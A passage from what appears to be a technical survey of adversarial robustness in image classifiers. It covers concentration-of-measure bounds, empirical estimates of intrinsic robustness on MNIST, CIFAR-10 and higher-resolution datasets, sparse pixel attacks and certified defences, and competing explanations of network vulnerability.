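This proof doesn't use the volume of the sets. Small volume matters because large sets can't be far apart. By Marton's symmetric bound, if two sets in the unit cube are more than 2b coordinate changes apart, at least one has volume at most exp(−2b²/n).

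To apply the theorem to the two-class mixture, let the set for class A be all inputs with at least 550 ones, and the set for class B all inputs with at most 450. Each set contains more than 99.9% of its class, and the two sets are 100 changes apart. The theorem gives a classifier that withstands 49 changes on about 99.9% of inputs, and majority vote does at least as well.

Pal and colleagues' own example uses two flat slabs in the cube whose coordinates run from −1 to 1. Inputs in class 1 are uniform over the points with |x₁| ≤ w/2, and inputs in class 2 over the points with |x₂| ≤ w/2, where w is small. The slabs are thickened versions of two subspaces, x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0. They cross, but few inputs from either class are near the crossing. The classifier from the theorem therefore fails, under changes of Euclidean length up to r, on at most a fraction

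w/2 + 2r

of inputs. For w = 0.01 and r = 0.02 this is 4.5%. Each slab takes up a share w/2 of the cube, which is exponentially small only if w shrinks exponentially with n.

Under Hamming distance, the same two classes can't be separated robustly, because robustness requires the classes to be apart in the distance that limits the adversary. An adversary can move an input from class 1 to the crossing by setting x₂ close to 0, and can reach the same points from class 2 by setting x₁ close to 0. Any label a classifier gives these points is wrong for one of the two original inputs, so an adversary who can change one coordinate can make any classifier fail on at least half of all inputs.

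To guard against changed pixels, Pal and colleagues build a classifier out of boxes, each of which allows a range of values for every pixel. The distance from a picture to a box is the number of pixels outside their ranges, and the classifier gives a picture the label of its nearest box. If the nearest box with a different label is m pixels farther away, changing fewer than m/2 pixels can't alter the label. This guarantees the correct label for at least half of the MNIST test digits under any change of up to 13 pixels, compared with 12 for the best earlier method they tested. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the same format, the figure is 22 pixels, compared with 16.

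These guarantees are well below the limit for independent pixels. With 784 independent coordinates and an initial error of 1%, the general bound allows half of all inputs to be as many as 59 changes from an error. The box classifier therefore doesn't show that the structure of real pictures lets a classifier beat that limit. Pal and colleagues found the classifier hard to train on more complicated pictures, because its regions have to be boxes aligned with the pixel axes.

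## Measurements of concentration in image data

Nobody knows the distribution that photographs come from, so we can't check directly whether it meets the conditions of these theorems. Several groups have instead tried to measure concentration from samples. They estimate the smallest adversarial risk that any classifier with initial error ε could have, which is the smallest probability that a set of probability ε can have after expansion. If this is much larger than ε, no classifier with that error rate can be robust, but if it is only slightly larger, concentration doesn't prevent robustness.

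### Estimating concentration from a sample

In *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019), Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues replaced probabilities with fractions of a sample of images. They looked for a set that contains at least a fraction ε of the sampled images and whose expansion contains as few of them as possible.

Estimating concentration from a sample of images fails if every set is allowed. The images are usually far apart, so a set made of tiny neighbourhoods around 1% of them can expand without reaching any of the others. The adversarial risk then appears to be 1%, whatever the true distribution is. The search therefore has to be restricted to a family of simple sets.

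For such a family, let g(ε) be the smallest probability that a set can have after expansion if it starts with probability at least ε, and let ĝ(ε) be the same quantity measured in the sample. Suppose the sample is large enough that, for every set in the family and every expansion of one, the share of the sample is within t of the true probability. Then

g(ε − t) − t ≤ ĝ(ε) ≤ g(ε + t) + t.

The upper bound comes from the set that expands least among those with true probability at least ε + t. This set contains at least a share ε of the sample, so it is a candidate in the search, and its expansion contains at most a share g(ε + t) + t of the sample. The lower bound follows in the same way from the set that the search returns.

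The expansions also have to be simple, which rules out some obvious choices. For sets defined by a neural network, no suitable bound on the expansions' complexity was known. When Mahloujifar and colleagues tried such sets anyway, the results on the sample differed widely from the results on new images.

For Euclidean distance, the error region was a union of T balls, which expands into a union of larger balls. For maximum-change distance, which is the largest change to any single coordinate, the error region was everything outside a union of T boxes. Both families can approximate any reasonable set if T is large enough. Under mild conditions on the distribution, the estimate converges to the true value with probability 1 if the sample size grows at least as fast as T⁴.

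The theorem assumes that the search finds the best set in the family, but finding it is too hard in practice. For maximum-change distance, the researchers grouped the images in the densest parts of the sample into clusters and drew a box around each cluster. Sets found this way show that slowly expanding error regions exist, but not that robustness is impossible, because a better search might find a set that expands even less.

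The researchers tested the method on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes. They compared the results with networks that Aleksander Madry and colleagues had trained on adversarial examples. On MNIST, with changes of up to 0.3 of the brightness range per pixel, the network's error rose from 1.2% to 10.7% under attack. The best error region from the search expanded from 1.35% to 8.3%, so the network seemed close to the limit. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to eight brightness steps (8/255) per pixel, the network's error rose from 12.7% to 53%, while the error region expanded from 14.2% to only 29%.

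The gap was also large on MNIST for Euclidean distance. At a distance of 1.5, the best robust network cited had an error of 20% under attack, while an error region of about the same initial size expanded to 2.1%.

### Half-spaces

Even the apparent limit on MNIST turned out to be due to the search method. In *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) used a much simpler family of sets, half-spaces. A half-space contains all pictures for which some weighted sum of the pixel values, w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, is at most a given threshold. The maximum-change distance from a picture outside the half-space to the half-space is the amount by which the sum exceeds the threshold, divided by |w₁| + … + |wₙ|. Expanding a half-space gives another half-space, so the pictures within a given distance of it are easy to count.

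Suppose a classifier errs on the brightest 5% of pictures. Shifting every pixel value by 8/255 changes a picture's average brightness by at most about 3.1% of the full range, so it can cause errors only on pictures that were already nearly bright enough. If average brightness varies widely from picture to picture, few pictures are that close to the threshold.

The search is for weights that make the sum vary as much as possible relative to |w₁| + … + |wₙ|. It starts from the principal components, the directions in which the pictures vary most, and raises their weights to different powers.

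Prescott and colleagues checked the method on artificial data for which the minimum expansion is known. For 784 independent standard normal coordinates, an error region of probability 5% must expand to a probability of at least 25.95% if each coordinate can change by 1. The half-space search found a region that expanded to 26.4%, but the best region from the box search expanded to 89.8%. The half-space search came within one percentage point of the true minimum with only about 1,000 samples.

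The researchers also found much more robust error regions in real images. The table gives results on images they had not used in the search, with an initial error of about 1% for MNIST and 5% to 6% for CIFAR-10.

| Dataset | Maximum change | Adversarial risk, boxes | Adversarial risk, half-space |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 3.6% | 1.35% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 7.2% | 1.75% |
| MNIST | 0.4 | 9.9% | 1.98% |
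| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 8.1% | 5.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 18.1% | 6.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 28.8% | 7.3% |

Prescott and colleagues identify three sources of error in such an estimate: the family may not contain the best set, the sample may be unrepresentative, and the search may miss the best set in the family. A richer family reduces the first error but usually increases the other two. For these images, the first error can't be large. An expansion always contains the original set, so the true value for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 lies between 5% and about 6.3%, and a better search could not change the result much.

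A classifier with this error region would correctly label about 94% of CIFAR-10 pictures even under attack. But the estimate only shows that such an error region exists. To build the classifier, someone would need to know the correct label everywhere and then deliberately mislabel the pictures in the half-space.

### Errors on ambiguous pictures

Real classifiers' mistakes don't resemble the sets that expand least. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (Zhang and Evans, 2021) gives an example in which two classes form round Gaussian clouds. For small ε, the set that expands least under Euclidean distance is at the outer edge of one cloud, as far as possible from the other class. Inputs there are the easiest to classify, whereas ordinary classifiers make most of their mistakes near the boundary between the clouds.

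To get a more realistic limit, Zhang and Evans considered only error regions in which people also tend to disagree about the labels. They used a dataset that records how a group of people labelled each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures. The label uncertainty of a picture is

1 − (share choosing the official label) + (largest share choosing any other label).

An image's label uncertainty ranges from 0, if everyone agrees with the official label, to 2, if everyone agrees on a different one. It is 0.5 if 70% of people choose the official label and 20% choose the most popular alternative. More than 80% of the images score below 0.1. The images that leading robust networks misclassified had an average score between 0.17 and 0.23.

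The search therefore accepted only error regions with an average uncertainty of at least 0.17. For an initial error of 8% and a maximum change of 8/255, this restriction lowered the highest possible robust accuracy from about 90% to about 82%. The best network at the time reached 66%.

The 82% figure is less certain than the half-space result, and the true limit under Zhang and Evans's condition could be higher. They searched unions of cubes, and in the earlier experiments, searches over box-shaped sets had missed much better error regions. They also had only 10,000 images with the necessary labels, and they kept half of those for testing.

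Ambiguous images also account for only a small part of existing networks' vulnerability to adversarial examples. When Zhang and Evans let one robust network abstain on the 2% of images with the most uncertain labels, its robust accuracy rose only from 59.5% to 60.4%.

### How close networks have come to these limits

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collects results for 186 networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests networks with a standard set of attacks. In July 2026, the newest network on the leaderboard was from 2024. The leaderboard's best network for CIFAR-10 correctly classifies 93.6% of unaltered images and 75.3% under attacks that change each pixel value by at most 8/255.

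| CIFAR-10, maximum change 8/255 | Error without attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Madry's network, 2018 | 12.7% | 47% |
| Best network in the comparison by Zhang and Evans, 2021 | about 8% | 66% |
| Best network on RobustBench, July 2026 | 6.4% | 75.3% |
| Limit estimated with boxes | 5.9% | 82% |
| Limit estimated for uncertain labels | 8% | 82% |
| Limit estimated with a half-space | 5.2% | 93.7% |

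The best network's error rises by 18 percentage points under attack, compared with about one point for the half-space, so concentration explains very little of this vulnerability. The same is true for Euclidean distance. The best network's error rises from 4.5% to 12.7% at a distance of 0.5, but the union of balls that Mahloujifar and colleagues found expands only from 5.1% to 5.8% at almost the same distance.

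The robust accuracies use the corrupted-instance definition and the limits use the error-region definition, but the two usually agree here because changes this small rarely alter the correct label of a photograph.

### What the measurements imply for changed pixels

All these measurements use Euclidean or maximum-change distance, but the Euclidean ones also have implications for Hamming distance. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing b of them moves an image a Euclidean distance of at most √b. An error region that is hard to reach in Euclidean distance is therefore also hard to reach by changing a few pixels.

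On MNIST, Mahloujifar and colleagues found an error region that contains 1.07% of the digits, with 10.1% of the digits in it or within Euclidean distance 4.74 of it. With pixel values between 0 and 1, changing 22 pixels moves an image by at most √22, or about 4.69, so an adversary limited to 22 pixels can reach the region from at most 10.1% of the digits. If the 784 pixels were independent fair bits, then by Harper's theorem at least about 23% of images would be within 22 pixel changes of any region of this size.

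Gilmer and colleagues constructed a set that contains 1% of handwritten digits and lies at an average Euclidean distance of 6.59 from a random digit. Moving a random digit into this set therefore requires changing at least 6.59², or about 43.4, pixels on average. If the 784 pixels were independent, McDiarmid's inequality would limit the average to 42.5 changes for any set of probability 1%, whatever the distribution of each pixel. The minimum for handwritten digits is already slightly above this limit. The real average is probably higher, because 43.4 changes would be enough only if every changed pixel went all the way from black to white or back.

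The CIFAR-10 results don't allow a similar comparison. The largest Euclidean distance in that experiment was 0.98, which is less than a full change to one colour value.

Half-spaces could also give a direct estimate under Hamming distance. One can count the changes a picture needs to enter a half-space by changing the values with the largest possible effect on the weighted sum first and stopping when the sum reaches the threshold.

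### The same pictures at several resolutions

The pictures in these measurements are at most 32 pixels wide, but concentration should matter most when n is large. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues therefore studied larger pictures. They shrank high-resolution images so that each dataset contains the same scenes at several sizes.

The measurements cover three datasets. VegSeed contains 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes. Food-30 contains 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes. ResynthDB contains 17,411 AI-generated images, and the task is to identify which of ten image generators made each one.

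The first experiment tested whether the classes are localized. For each class, the researchers drew a box around all its pictures, with sides along the principal components. They wrote the volume of the box as e^(−λn), so a larger λ means a smaller volume for the same n. The typical side length is e^(−λ) times the brightness range, which is about 45% of the range when λ is 0.80 and about 5% when λ is 2.91.

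| Dataset | Average λ of a class, 32 × 32 | Average λ of a class, 96 × 96 | λ of whole dataset, 32 × 32 | λ of whole dataset, 96 × 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.80 | 2.91 | 0.43 | 2.31 |
| Food-30 | 0.82 | 2.27 | 0.65 | 1.86 |
| ResynthDB | 1.28 | 2.70 | 1.17 | 2.46 |

The classes take up a tiny share of the cube, and λ rises with the resolution. But the whole datasets also have large values of λ, so much of this localization isn't specific to the classes and doesn't separate them. It arises because neighbouring pixels are similar in almost any picture, which makes the box very thin in many directions.

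The values of λ are also uncertain because there are few original pictures. A box has zero volume unless there are more pictures than coordinates, and a 96 × 96 colour picture has 27,648 coordinates. VegSeed has only 300 photographs per class, so the researchers made 100 variants of each by rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing it, which gave 30,000 pictures per class. They describe this as a numerical device, not a faithful sample of the class.

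When there are barely more pictures than coordinates, the smallest principal components look narrower than they are. According to random-matrix theory, this effect increases λ by about 0.03 for 32 × 32 pictures and 0.39 for 96 × 96 pictures, given 30,000 independent Gaussian samples. The difference would account for about a sixth of the rise in λ from 0.80 to 2.91. The effect is probably stronger for variants of the same 300 photographs.

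The box is also only guaranteed to contain the pictures used to draw it. In any fixed direction, a new picture from the same distribution falls outside the range of 30,000 earlier ones with probability about 1 in 15,000. Over 27,648 independent directions, the chance of falling outside in at least one is about 84%. A box that contained most of the class would have to be larger.

### The changed-pixel bound with measured volumes

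One can use these volumes to test whether Shafahi and colleagues' theorem about changed pixels applies to such pictures. The theorem's guarantee weakens as the largest probability density of a class rises. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues put their values of λ into the Euclidean version of the theorem and found that it guarantees nothing. Neither paper includes the calculation for changed pixels, but it is short.

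If a class lies in a region of volume e^(−λn), its density must be at least e^(λn) somewhere. The theorem then guarantees nothing for budgets below √λ · n. For VegSeed at 32 × 32, it can guarantee something only if the adversary may change more than 2,748 of the 3,072 values. At 96 × 96, the necessary budget is about 47,000, more than the picture's 27,648 values. The table gives the necessary budget as a share of all coordinates.

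| Dataset | 32 × 32 | 48 × 48 | 64 × 64 | 96 × 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 89% | 116% | 135% | 171% |
| Food-30 | 91% | 108% | 124% | 151% |
| ResynthDB | 113% | 129% | 142% | 164% |

The bound therefore guarantees nothing for these pictures. For an adversary who can change 1% of the values, the theorem gives a guarantee only if λ is below 0.0001. The sides of the box would then typically span 99.99% of the brightness range. The uncertainty about λ hardly matters, because even values a thousand times smaller than the measured ones would be too large.

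Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider it generally intractable to check whether the classes of real images are far enough apart for a robust classifier to exist.

(They also correct a misprint in the Euclidean theorem. The exponent should be −πr², not −2πr². With the correct exponent, the distance that covers 99% of a class with U = 1 is about 0.95, not 0.71.)

### Attacks at higher resolution

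Because the theory was inconclusive, the researchers attacked trained networks. They tested four network designs under each of four conditions: no defence, training on adversarial examples, JPEG compression of the input, and noise removal. For each dataset, they trained a separate network for every combination of design and condition at image widths of 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels, 192 networks in total.

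The attack follows the network's gradient in small steps until the prediction becomes wrong. The researchers recorded the mean squared change per value that was enough to make the network misclassify 90% of the pictures it had classified correctly. The table gives this distortion for the most robust network at each size, along with the Euclidean length of the whole change.

| Dataset | Distortion, 64 × 64 | Distortion, 400 × 400 | Reduction | Length, 64 × 64 | Length, 400 × 400 |
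|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 6.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 15-fold | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food-30 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 6-fold | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| ResynthDB | 7.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 23-fold | 0.9 | 1.2 |

For VegSeed, the typical change per value fell from about seven brightness steps out of 255 to fewer than two. The trend also held for less robust networks. On Food-30 and ResynthDB, every combination of network design and defence could be fooled with less distortion at 400 × 400 than at 64 × 64.

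The distortion is an average per value, and the largest pictures have 39 times as many values as the smallest. The Euclidean length of the change therefore rose by a factor of 1.3 to 2.7. If the length had stayed constant, as the theorems for uniform inputs suggest, the distortion would have fallen 39-fold. If the larger pictures had only repeated the pixels of the smaller ones, the length needed to fool the best possible classifier would have grown 6.25-fold, in proportion to the width, and the distortion would not have changed. The measured values lie between the two cases, closer to constant length.

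Making a network give a particular wrong label took more distortion than causing just any error. At 64 × 64, the average distortion was 3.5 to 3.8 times as high. At 400 × 400, the ratio was lower for VegSeed (2.3) and Food-30 (2.6) but higher for ResynthDB (3.9). Measured by length, the changes needed for a targeted attack were up to twice as large.

These results are hard to attribute to the number of coordinates alone. One of the four designs uses CLIP, an OpenAI image network that resizes every picture to 224 × 224 before processing it. The network therefore receives the same number of values at every resolution, but the distortion needed for this design on VegSeed without any defence still fell tenfold. The volume measurements don't help explain the trend either, since they cover widths of 32 to 96 pixels and overlap with the attacks only at 64.

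A larger picture also doesn't have to be easier to attack. A classifier could shrink a 400 × 400 picture to 64 × 64 by averaging neighbouring pixels and then use the smaller network. Averaging never increases the mean squared change, so the adversary would need at least as much distortion as against the smaller network. This classifier would lose the fine detail that makes the larger networks more accurate on unaltered pictures. The larger networks' extra vulnerability therefore seems to come at least partly from how they use that detail. This fits the large effect on ResynthDB, where Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that the networks have to rely on weaker cues.

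## Sparse attacks on trained networks and other explanations of them

The attacks in the resolution study could alter every pixel a little. To compare trained networks with the theorem about classifiers, we need attacks under Hamming distance. These sparse attacks, or ℓ₀ attacks, change only a few coordinates but can set them to any value. The best ones fool networks with far fewer changes than the theorem's budgets allow, so concentration of measure can't be the main reason these networks fail.

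Papers on sparse attacks count changes in two ways. Some treat every colour value as a coordinate, so a 32 × 32 colour picture has 3,072 coordinates. Others count a pixel once, however many of its three colour values change, so the same picture has 1,024. For grey pictures, such as those in MNIST, the two counts are the same.

### Changed colour values

Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, count colour values, which are also the coordinates behind the budgets of 85, 168 and about 1,180 changes for the three common picture sizes. Their attack looks for the fewest changes that make a network misclassify a picture. The number of changes has no slope for an optimiser to follow, so they replace it with a smooth approximation, the sum of

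z² / (z² + 0.001)

over all values, where z is the change to a value on a scale from 0 to 1. A term is close to 0 for a tiny change and close to 1 for a large one. The attack lowers this sum and the correct label's lead over the other labels at the same time. After each step it resets the smallest changes to zero.

The table gives results after 1,000 steps. Pictures that a network misclassifies without an attack count as needing no changes, as in the theorem. The last column shows how many changes the general bound allows for half of all inputs, assuming independent coordinates and the same initial error.

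| Network | Error without attack | Median changes | In error after at most 50 changes | General bound for half of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, first robustly trained network | about 1% | 16 | 100% | 59 |
| MNIST, second robustly trained network | about 0.5% | 9 | 100% | 62 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 5.2% | 5 | 100% | 100 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against small changes to every value | 10.3% | 11 | 95% | 92 |
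| CIFAR-10, trained against changes with a limited total size | about 13% | 32 | 73% | 89 |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 23.5% | 5 | 96% | 559 |
| ImageNet, trained against small changes to every value | 27.7% | 23 | 65% | 539 |

The budgets of 85, 168 and about 1,180 apply to raising the error from 1% to 99%. On MNIST, 50 changes are enough to fool either network on more than 99.9% of digits. For the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, 24 changes cause an error on 99.2% of pictures, and for the ordinary ImageNet network, 100 changes do so on 99.7%. These counts are upper limits on the true distances, because a better attack could only find closer errors.

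The median is also the same for the ordinary CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, although ImageNet pictures have 49 times as many values. A budget proportional to √n would be seven times as large for ImageNet. The two networks also differ in design and task, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of n on the distance.

Real pixels are not independent, so the general bound doesn't apply to them directly. On MNIST we can instead use the error region that Mahloujifar and colleagues found, which contains 1.07% of the digits. At most 10.1% of the digits are within 22 pixel changes of this region. The two trained networks have error rates no higher than 1.07%, yet 22 changes fool each of them on more than half of the digits. Some of these changes may alter the digit, as in the experiments of Tramèr and colleagues, but the median number of changes needed to fool the second network is only 9.

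### Changed pixels

The one-pixel attack, an early sparse attack, used evolutionary search to find a single pixel that could change a network's answer. Changing one pixel is rarely enough to cause an error. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ₀ Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) gives exact counts of the vulnerable pictures for eight small networks, based on the first 100 test pictures of each dataset. On MNIST, between 1% and 5% of the correctly classified digits had a pixel that could cause an error. On CIFAR-10, 9 of 70 pictures had one.

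Exact checks quickly become difficult as the number of changed pixels grows. A 784-pixel image of a digit has about 307,000 pairs of pixels and 16 billion sets of four, and each pixel in a set can take any value. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen made the best exact method about three times as fast on its hardest cases, but these could still take hours for a single image on eight GPUs. When more pixels can change, researchers rely on attacks.

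The newest figures come from *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), which counts whole pixels. Its attack starts with a random set of pixels and repeatedly swaps some of them for others, guided by the network's gradient, which predicts the effect of a small change to each value. The attack sets each new pixel to an extreme colour and keeps a swap only if it brings the picture closer to being misclassified.

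The last rule matters most, because a full change to a pixel is too large for the gradient to predict its effect reliably. The paper illustrates this with a simple model of a 1,024-pixel picture. The adversary can change 20 pixels and succeeds after finding at least 10 of the 50 that help. If the gradient carries no information, a search that accepts every step succeeds at most about once in 70 million steps, while one that keeps only improvements needs about 300 steps on average. In the experiments, each attack ran for at most 10,000 steps, far fewer than MUCIO would need.

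The table gives the share of all test pictures that a network classified correctly both before and after the attack.

| Network | Pixels the attack may change | Still correct |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 5 | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 10 | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10, nine networks trained against faint changes | 20 | 3.1% to 11.8% |
| CIFAR-10, two networks trained against sparse changes | 20 | 34.8% and 58.0% |
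| ImageNet, ordinary | 20 | 17.2% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 50 | 3.3% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 100 | 0.9% |
| ImageNet, four networks trained against faint changes | 50 | 4.0% to 26.4% |

Changing 50 pixels can change 150 colour values, so these numbers need a separate budget, counted in pixels. If we treat each pixel as one coordinate, the theorem requires only that different pixels are independent, and the three colours within a pixel can depend on each other in any way. The budget for raising the error from 1% to 99% is then 97 pixels for a CIFAR-10 picture and about 680 for an ImageNet one. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network fails on 99.9% of pictures with 10 changed pixels, and the ordinary ImageNet network fails on 99.1% with 100 changed pixels.

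Training against sparse attacks makes networks much more robust to them. The two CIFAR-10 networks in the fourth row were trained on pictures with up to 120 changed pixels. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) describes an improved version of this training for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The improved version raised the share of pictures still classified correctly after an attack on 10 pixels from 41.6% to 52.8%, while accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 67.0% to 64.3%. If concentration were the limiting factor, gains of this size would have required a much lower error on unaltered pictures.

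### Guarantees for a number of changed pixels

Surviving today's attacks doesn't prove that a network is robust, because a stronger attack may appear later. A certified defence guarantees that changing up to a given number of pixels can't alter the network's answer for a particular picture.

The defence in Levine and Feizi's *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (2019) removes most of an image's pixels, keeping k chosen at random, and uses a network to classify what remains. It repeats this many times and returns the most common label.

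Suppose an adversary changes b of the n pixels. If a random selection of k pixels contains none of the changed ones, the network receives exactly the same input as before the attack and gives the same answer. The attack can therefore affect a label's share of the votes by at most the probability that the selection contains a changed pixel, which is

Δ = 1 − C(n − b, k) / C(n, k).

A label with more than 1/2 + Δ of the votes keeps its majority after any such attack. For MNIST, Levine and Feizi keep 45 of the 784 pixels. An attack on eight pixels can then shift at most 38% of the votes, so a label with more than 88% of them keeps its majority. With 12 changed pixels, Δ exceeds 50% and no picture can be certified this way. Keeping fewer pixels makes Δ smaller but gives the network less information, and accuracy falls from about 97% with 45 pixels to about 32% with five.

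The guarantee holds only with high probability, because the defence estimates the vote shares from a random sample. *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) improves the analysis, so the same votes certify robustness to more changes.

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ₀ Adversarial Attacks*, avoid random selections through feature partitioning, which divides the pixels among many small networks so that each pixel goes to exactly one. Changing a pixel can therefore change at most one network's vote. Each vote that moves from the leading label to the runner-up reduces the gap between them by two, so the leading label stays ahead if the number of changed pixels is less than half the gap.

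For CIFAR-10 they use 115 networks, each of which receives only eight or nine of the 1,024 pixels. If 61 networks vote "cat" and 34 vote "dog", an adversary who changes 13 pixels can at best narrow the vote to 48 against 47, so "cat" still wins. A second round of voting between the two leading labels uses the votes for other labels and certifies a little more. These guarantees hold with certainty, and they also cover an adversary who alters the same pixels in the training pictures.

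The next table gives median certificates. A median certificate of k pixels means that, for at least half of the test pictures, the defence guarantees the correct label under any change of up to k pixels.

| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized ablation, original analysis | 8 | 7 | 16 |
| Randomized ablation, improved analysis | 10 | 10 | – |
| Feature partitioning with a second round | 12 | 13 | – |
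| Boxes, from Pal and colleagues | 13 | – | – |

These defences reduce accuracy. Feature partitioning correctly classifies only 87.2% of unaltered MNIST digits and 62.4% of CIFAR-10 pictures with the settings that give the medians in the table. Like the box classifier's guarantees, these certificates are well below the general bound, which allows median distances of about 45 and 41 pixels at such high error rates.

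A defence can also withstand many more changes than its certificate guarantees. Levine and Feizi had to change a median of 31 pixels to fool their own MNIST classifier, almost four times the certified eight. They used the sparse attacks available in 2019, and newer ones might succeed with fewer changes.

### Why a few coordinates can be enough

The theorem gives a number of changes that is enough to reach an error even when errors are as hard to reach as possible. It doesn't explain why the errors of trained networks are so much easier to reach. There are several other explanations for the weakness of networks, but only one directly predicts anything about Hamming distance.

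That account comes from Adi Shamir, Itay Safran, Eyal Ronen and Orr Dunkelman (2019). They argue that in a network with m classes, changing about m coordinates should be enough to obtain any chosen label, however many coordinates the input has. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that the input space divides into regions where every label's score is a linear function of the coordinates. Within one region, an adversary who changes m coordinates can generally give the m scores any desired values, because m linear equations in m unknowns usually have a solution. If the solution lies outside the region or requires impossible pixel values, the adversary has to proceed in stages or use more coordinates.

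MNIST and CIFAR-10 have ten classes each, so their medians of 5 to 32 changes are of the right order of magnitude. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so the account predicts about 1,000 changes for a chosen label. An adversary who accepts any wrong label needs far fewer, because only one other score has to exceed the correct label's, a single condition instead of 1,000. The median of five changes for the ordinary ImageNet network therefore doesn't test the prediction about m.

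*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* measured how well the gradient predicts the effect of changing a pixel. On nine robustly trained CIFAR-10 networks, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was only 0.10 to 0.28, and on the ordinary network it was slightly negative. A single linear formula is therefore a poor guide to changes this large. However, the effects of different pixels nearly add up. When the attack swapped one changed pixel for another, the correlation between the combined effect and the sum of the two separate effects was at least 0.95. An adversary can therefore collect helpful pixels one by one, even if the gradient doesn't show which ones they are.

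### Random networks

A second line of work shows that networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples even before training. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (Daniely, 2025) proves this for convolutional networks, the standard design for images, when their weights are random. Earlier papers covered networks in which every unit in a layer connects to every unit in the next.

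The proof applies concentration of measure to rotations instead of inputs. A suitable random first layer has no preferred direction, so rotating the input has the same effect as drawing new weights. If the network's functions are symmetric around zero, negating the input negates the output, so the two possible answers cover equal shares of the input's rotations. By concentration, most rotations are then close to one that gives the opposite answer. The proof doesn't depend on the distribution of real inputs, so the theorem holds for any fixed input with high probability over the weights.

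Daniely's bound implies that, for a network with a fully connected first layer and 150,528 input coordinates, a change of 3.4% of the input's Euclidean length reverses the answer with probability at least 99%. Such a change can be spread over all coordinates, so the theorem doesn't imply a small Hamming distance. It also doesn't cover trained networks.

A simple random classifier suggests how many changes an adversary might need under Hamming distance. Its input has 150,528 coordinates, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and it classifies by the sign of a weighted sum, with each weight drawn from the standard normal distribution. For half of all inputs, changing about 35 coordinates is enough to reverse the sign, because the adversary can choose those with the largest weights. If all weights were equal, it would take about 131 changes. Unequal weights therefore make the classifier much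 easier to attack than the theorem's worst case, although the number of changes needed still grows almost as fast as √n.

### Fragile features and superposition

Andrew Ilyas and colleagues (2019) trace adversarial examples to the data. In their account, images contain patterns that predict the label well but that a small change can reverse, and a network trained for accuracy learns to use them. To test this, they slightly altered training images so that a network gave them wrong labels, then trained a new network on the altered images with those labels. The new network still classified unaltered images correctly much more often than chance, so the alterations must have contained patterns useful for ordinary classification.

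This account applies beyond networks, since any learning method that optimizes for accuracy could pick up the same patterns. But it doesn't cover all possible classifiers, because a classifier could ignore those patterns. It also doesn't predict how many coordinates an adversary has to change.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) look for the cause in superposition, where a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the directions for different features overlap. If a feature's direction has an overlap of 0.1 with each of 50 others, activating each of those others by 0.1 activates the feature by 0.5. Ordinary inputs rarely activate so many overlapping features together, but an adversary can choose an input that does.

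Gorton and Lewis tested this in small networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. Making the features rarer in the data increased superposition and generally made the networks easier to attack. Training on adversarial examples reduced superposition. In ResNet18, a standard image network, they could measure superposition only indirectly, by how well another model reconstructed the network's internal activity from a few features. Reconstruction was better for robustly trained versions, as we would expect if they had less superposition. They couldn't change superposition directly in ResNet18, so these results don't show that it makes the network vulnerable to attack.

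The account applies only to networks, and the attacks on the small models were limited in Euclidean size. In this account, many small effects add up, which fits faint perturbations spread over a picture better than five large changes. A single pixel might still activate many overlapping features, but Gorton and Lewis did not test sparse attacks.

### Small margins

*How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) explains how a classifier can resist heavy random noise but fail after a small, deliberate change. Suppose the boundary between two labels is flat near an input with 3,072 coordinates. Random noise drawn from a ball whose radius is twice the distance to the boundary moves the input across it with probability below 10⁻¹⁹⁰, because almost all directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly parallel to the boundary.

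They observed the same contrast in networks trained to separate pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. A typical network classified 95.8% of test images correctly, and a directed attack succeeded on about 90% of images. For each of those images, they then tried 2,000 random perturbations, up to twice as large as the successful attack. At least one of these perturbations caused an error in only 0.17% of the images. With perturbations up to ten times as large, the share rose to 41%.

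These theorems cover any classifier whose boundary is not too irregular, whether or not it is a network, but they use Euclidean distance and do not predict the number of changed coordinates. They also assume that typical inputs lie close to the boundary. They therefore explain why random tests miss the weakness, but not why training leaves such a small margin.
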